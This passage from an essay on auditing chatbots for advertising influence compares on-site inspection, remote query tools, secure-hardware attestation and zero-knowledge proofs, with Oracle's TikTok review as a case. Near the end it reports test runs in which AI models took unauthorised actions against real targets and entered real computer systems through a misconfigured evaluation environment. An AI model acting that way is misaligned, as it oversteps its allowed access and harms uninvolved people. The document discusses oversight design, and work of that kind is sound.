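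Employees who fear for their jobs will tell an inspector less, so an inspection agreement should state in writing what staff may discuss, and it should protect those who keep to those limits.

Under the Digital Services Act, a company must publish its yearly audit report and may remove confidential passages, but it must send regulators the complete text with its reasons for the removals. This rule is sensible because it lets regulators see whether the company has removed a formula or an embarrassing result.

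### Supervised inspection on company premises

A company can have inspectors examine the material on site instead of sending it out. Under an arrangement like the Californian one, they would use the company's computers and take away only notes and results that both sides had checked. Casper and colleagues compare this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. The company has to provide rooms, computers and staff time, and the inspectors have to travel, but they can examine almost anything, including activations, gradients and launch memos.

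Strict security can hinder inspectors. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, anyone studying a model's internal workings works inside a sealed "weight enclave", where only tested and signed code may run. If the company's own staff test and sign the inspector's code, they will see the test questions. An outside security firm could approve the code instead.

Logging creates a similar conflict. RAND wants companies to log every sensitive interaction with the weights from level 2 upwards, but the Commission can order a provider to switch off logging that would compromise an evaluation. Both could accept a log that recorded who opened the weights, when, and how much data left the room, but not what the inspector asked.

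The company also controls the inspector's workspace. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times* told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the newspaper's experts' search results from one of two virtual machines. The experts had spent more than 150 hours on their searches that month. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper's side had requested. An inspector should keep an encrypted copy of the results somewhere the company cannot alter it.

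Regulators who inspect a chatbot's weights and code in a locked room can still remember what they read, and inspecting a model there does not prove that it is the one the public uses.

### Oracle's review of TikTok's code

The largest known attempt to have outsiders vet a platform's code began in 2022. The US government feared that China could use TikTok, then wholly controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. TikTok offered to store its American users' data with Oracle, a US software company, and to let Oracle review its source code at a dedicated centre in Maryland. To address the problem that Volkswagen's cars had exposed, Oracle would then build the app from the reviewed code, so that users got the version it had inspected.

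TikTok says it spent more than $2 billion on the wider programme, but the government rejected the plan as a substitute for a sale. In 2024 the government told a court that the source code had about two billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review even a fixed copy. Because the government did not trust ByteDance, it also doubted that anyone could monitor the company's compliance well enough. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business.

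The review showed that a company will let outside engineers read closely guarded code to avoid losing a market. It also showed that reading all the code is a poor plan. An inspector who wants to know whether ad data affects a chatbot's answers can trace that data through the code, as described earlier, without reading unrelated parts such as the code that draws buttons on the screen.

Oracle became a less independent reviewer in January 2026, when it acquired 15% of a new joint venture that took over much of TikTok's American business. Oracle also supplied the venture's cloud computers and checked its security. The venture took charge of protecting data and retraining the recommendation algorithm, but advertising stayed with companies under TikTok's global business. An inspector of chatbot ads would need to follow data across the same kind of boundary between companies. Neither Oracle nor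 TikTok has published a full account of what the reviewers found, so the public has been unable to check the results.

### Remote tools

A remote tool lets the inspector test the model without entering the company's building or removing the weights from it. The inspector writes a test and sends it to the company's system, which checks that the test is permitted, runs it on the model and returns only approved kinds of result. For example, it might return the average probability of a sponsor's name across 10,000 conversations with people in debt.

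Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector first experiments freely on a mock model and mock data, then submits the finished test to run on the real ones. They note that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface without seeing its weights.

Designers of such a tool have to consider what its results reveal. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to create a significant risk. But results that multiply weights by known activations can be dangerous, because someone with enough of them could solve simultaneous equations to recover the weights. The company therefore needs a way to object to particular requests. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate these disputes, since a company that could refuse any request could block the tests it feared most.

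Remote tools are particularly well suited to checking users' conversations. They can run the filter on real conversations without moving them from the company's storage, and send the inspector only totals, with no figure for any group smaller than, say, 20 people.

Building a flexible tool takes substantial engineering, and in 2024 Casper and colleagues considered it an open research problem. Running an approved test through such a tool should take few more resources than running it directly. The inspector still has to trust that the company ran the test on the right model and returned the real results.

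### Secure hardware

Some computer chips can create a sealed, encrypted area in which a program runs without the machine's owner being able to look inside or interfere. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this feature to build an audit in which neither side has to trust the other:

1. The auditor encrypts the test program and questions, the company encrypts the weights, and both send them into the sealed area, which alone can decrypt them.
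2. The area runs the test and produces a single overall result.
3. The chip signs a certificate that ties the result to fingerprints of the model and the test. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.
4. The certificate goes into a public log, where anyone can check the signature.

The audit keeps its questions hidden from the company and the model's weights hidden from the auditor. In a further step, the audited model runs in another sealed area and sends each user a certificate with the answer. This would show that the public is getting the model that passed the audit.

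Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The prototype ran on ordinary processors because the secure system they chose did not support the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU.

At those rates, the test of 27,600 conversations described earlier would cost about $800 if each conversation took 500 tokens, compared with $17 on the GPU. It would take one machine 87 days instead of 19 hours, though several machines could share the work. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of only about five times with GPUs that support sealed areas.

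Accuracy was a greater problem. The model's weights were compressed to four bits each to fit into memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. An auditor looking for a rise in failures from 2.0% to 2.5% could not assume that a compressed copy fails as often as the original. Secure GPUs would remove the need to compress this model, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues thought that a model too large for a single GPU would still need similar preparation.

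A certificate also depends on the chip, whose maker both sides have to trust. Schnabl and colleagues warn that a single broken chip could leak the weights or the test questions. Thiergart and colleagues add that makers of commercial AI chips do not promise protection against physical attacks. That is a serious gap when the chip sits in the data centre of the company under inspection. A neutral site would be safer, but the weights would have to be sent there encrypted. Even a perfect certificate does not show whether the test was any good or why the company trained the model as it did.

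### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A chatbot company first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to specific weights without disclosing them. When the chatbot answers a question, the company also computes a proof that those exact weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof using only mathematics, without having to trust a chip maker.

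The main obstacle is the time it takes to create a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a paper from March 2026, measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B and reports 388 seconds to create a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. At one proof per conversation, the test of 27,600 conversations would take one such system about four months. A spot check of 100 answers would take about 11 hours.

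The same paper proposes a much faster method, which commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then proves randomly chosen parts of it. This method provides less certainty because it relies on an assumption about how well different calculations can be told apart, not on a standard cryptographic assumption. Its proofs also contain some of the weights, so an auditor who collected a great many proofs might obtain a large share of the model.

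*NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer of a model separately, so that many computers can work at once. Its proofs are only about 7 kilobytes per layer, but that figure is for layers up to 768 numbers wide, and Llama-2-7B's layers are 4,096 wide.

Researchers are also trying to prove how a company trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with 0.125 billion to 13 billion parameters. It estimates how long a proof would take by adding up separate measurements of each type of operation, made with short texts and artificial data, so nobody has yet shown a complete training run of that size with a proof. Other users on the same machine made some measurements up to 70 times slower.

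Even a practical proof of training could miss an override. In the earlier example, ad clicks distorted a reward for resolving users' problems. A proof could confirm that the company calculated this reward correctly at every step, but someone would still have to check where the numbers came from to notice the distortion.

### Which method suits which question

An inspector can often answer a question about advertising without seeing much of the system. To check the threshold of a filter for financial hardship, for example, an inspector could invent 1,000 conversations, have people label them, and run them through the filter remotely. The inspector would also need the threshold's history, but not the weights or real users' conversations. If the threshold were too sensitive to share, the testing tool could report only whether the filter still caught at least 90% of the serious cases.

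Checking whether the weights favour a sponsor when users are vulnerable is much more intrusive. The inspector may need activations, gradients and several checkpoints, and won't know in advance which tests will be useful.

| Question | What the inspector needs | Suitable method | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the company loosened a placement filter? | Scores on labelled conversations; history of the threshold | Remote tool | The company could leave out a setting |
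| Do ads change answers as the chatbot writes them? | Complete inputs and answer probabilities, with ads on and off | Remote tool | Real conversations may identify users |
| Does the public get the model that passed? | Certified answers from the live service | Secure hardware; perhaps proofs later | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Did advertising data enter the reward? | Reward definitions, sources of data, launch records | Supervised inspection | Inspectors can remember what they read |
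| Do the weights favour sponsors when users are vulnerable? | Activations, gradients, old and new checkpoints | Supervised inspection, or a very flexible remote tool | Someone might copy or reconstruct the weights |

An inspector could start with the less intrusive questions and stop once there was enough evidence to settle the matter. Article 78 supports this approach because it limits authorities to the data they strictly need.

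### Whether access is too dangerous

Companies already give many people privileged access to their models. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The contractors, who had been vetted by outside vendors, generated around 133 million exchanges. Turning off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. A few contractors exploited a separate flaw to use a restricted model, Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations it reviewed, and nobody took any weights.

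Letting someone talk to a model is far less dangerous than giving them its weights. But some employees can access the weights, and other companies' data centres hold them. Anthropic says its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may also be more likely than auditors to pass trade secrets to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

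Suppose 200 people already have access to a company's weights, and an inspection adds four more who are each just as likely to leak them. The risk of a leak by someone with access would rise by about 2%. Inspectors who used only a remote tool would add less risk.

The objection is stronger when a regulator wants to take copies away. An authority that stored several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and its security might be worse than the companies'.

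Government testing has also gone wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested several models with safeguards off and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, the models took unauthorised actions against real targets, according to the blogger's account of Anthropic's report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured.

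These cases are good evidence that outside testing can harm people not involved in it. But the testers were measuring hacking ability, and their models could act on the internet. An inspector who wants to know whether a chatbot recommends payday loans can run it offline and give it saved search results.

The risk also depends on the model's age. ChatGPT's last checkpoint before ads dates from about the start of 2026. The same blogger considers GLM 5.3, a freely available model, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If that is even roughly right, a thief would gain few new abilities from a ChatGPT model almost a year old, although OpenAI would still not want competitors to study it. Theft of the newest, unreleased models would do the most damage, but those models show no ads to the public, so an advertising inspector would rarely need access to them.
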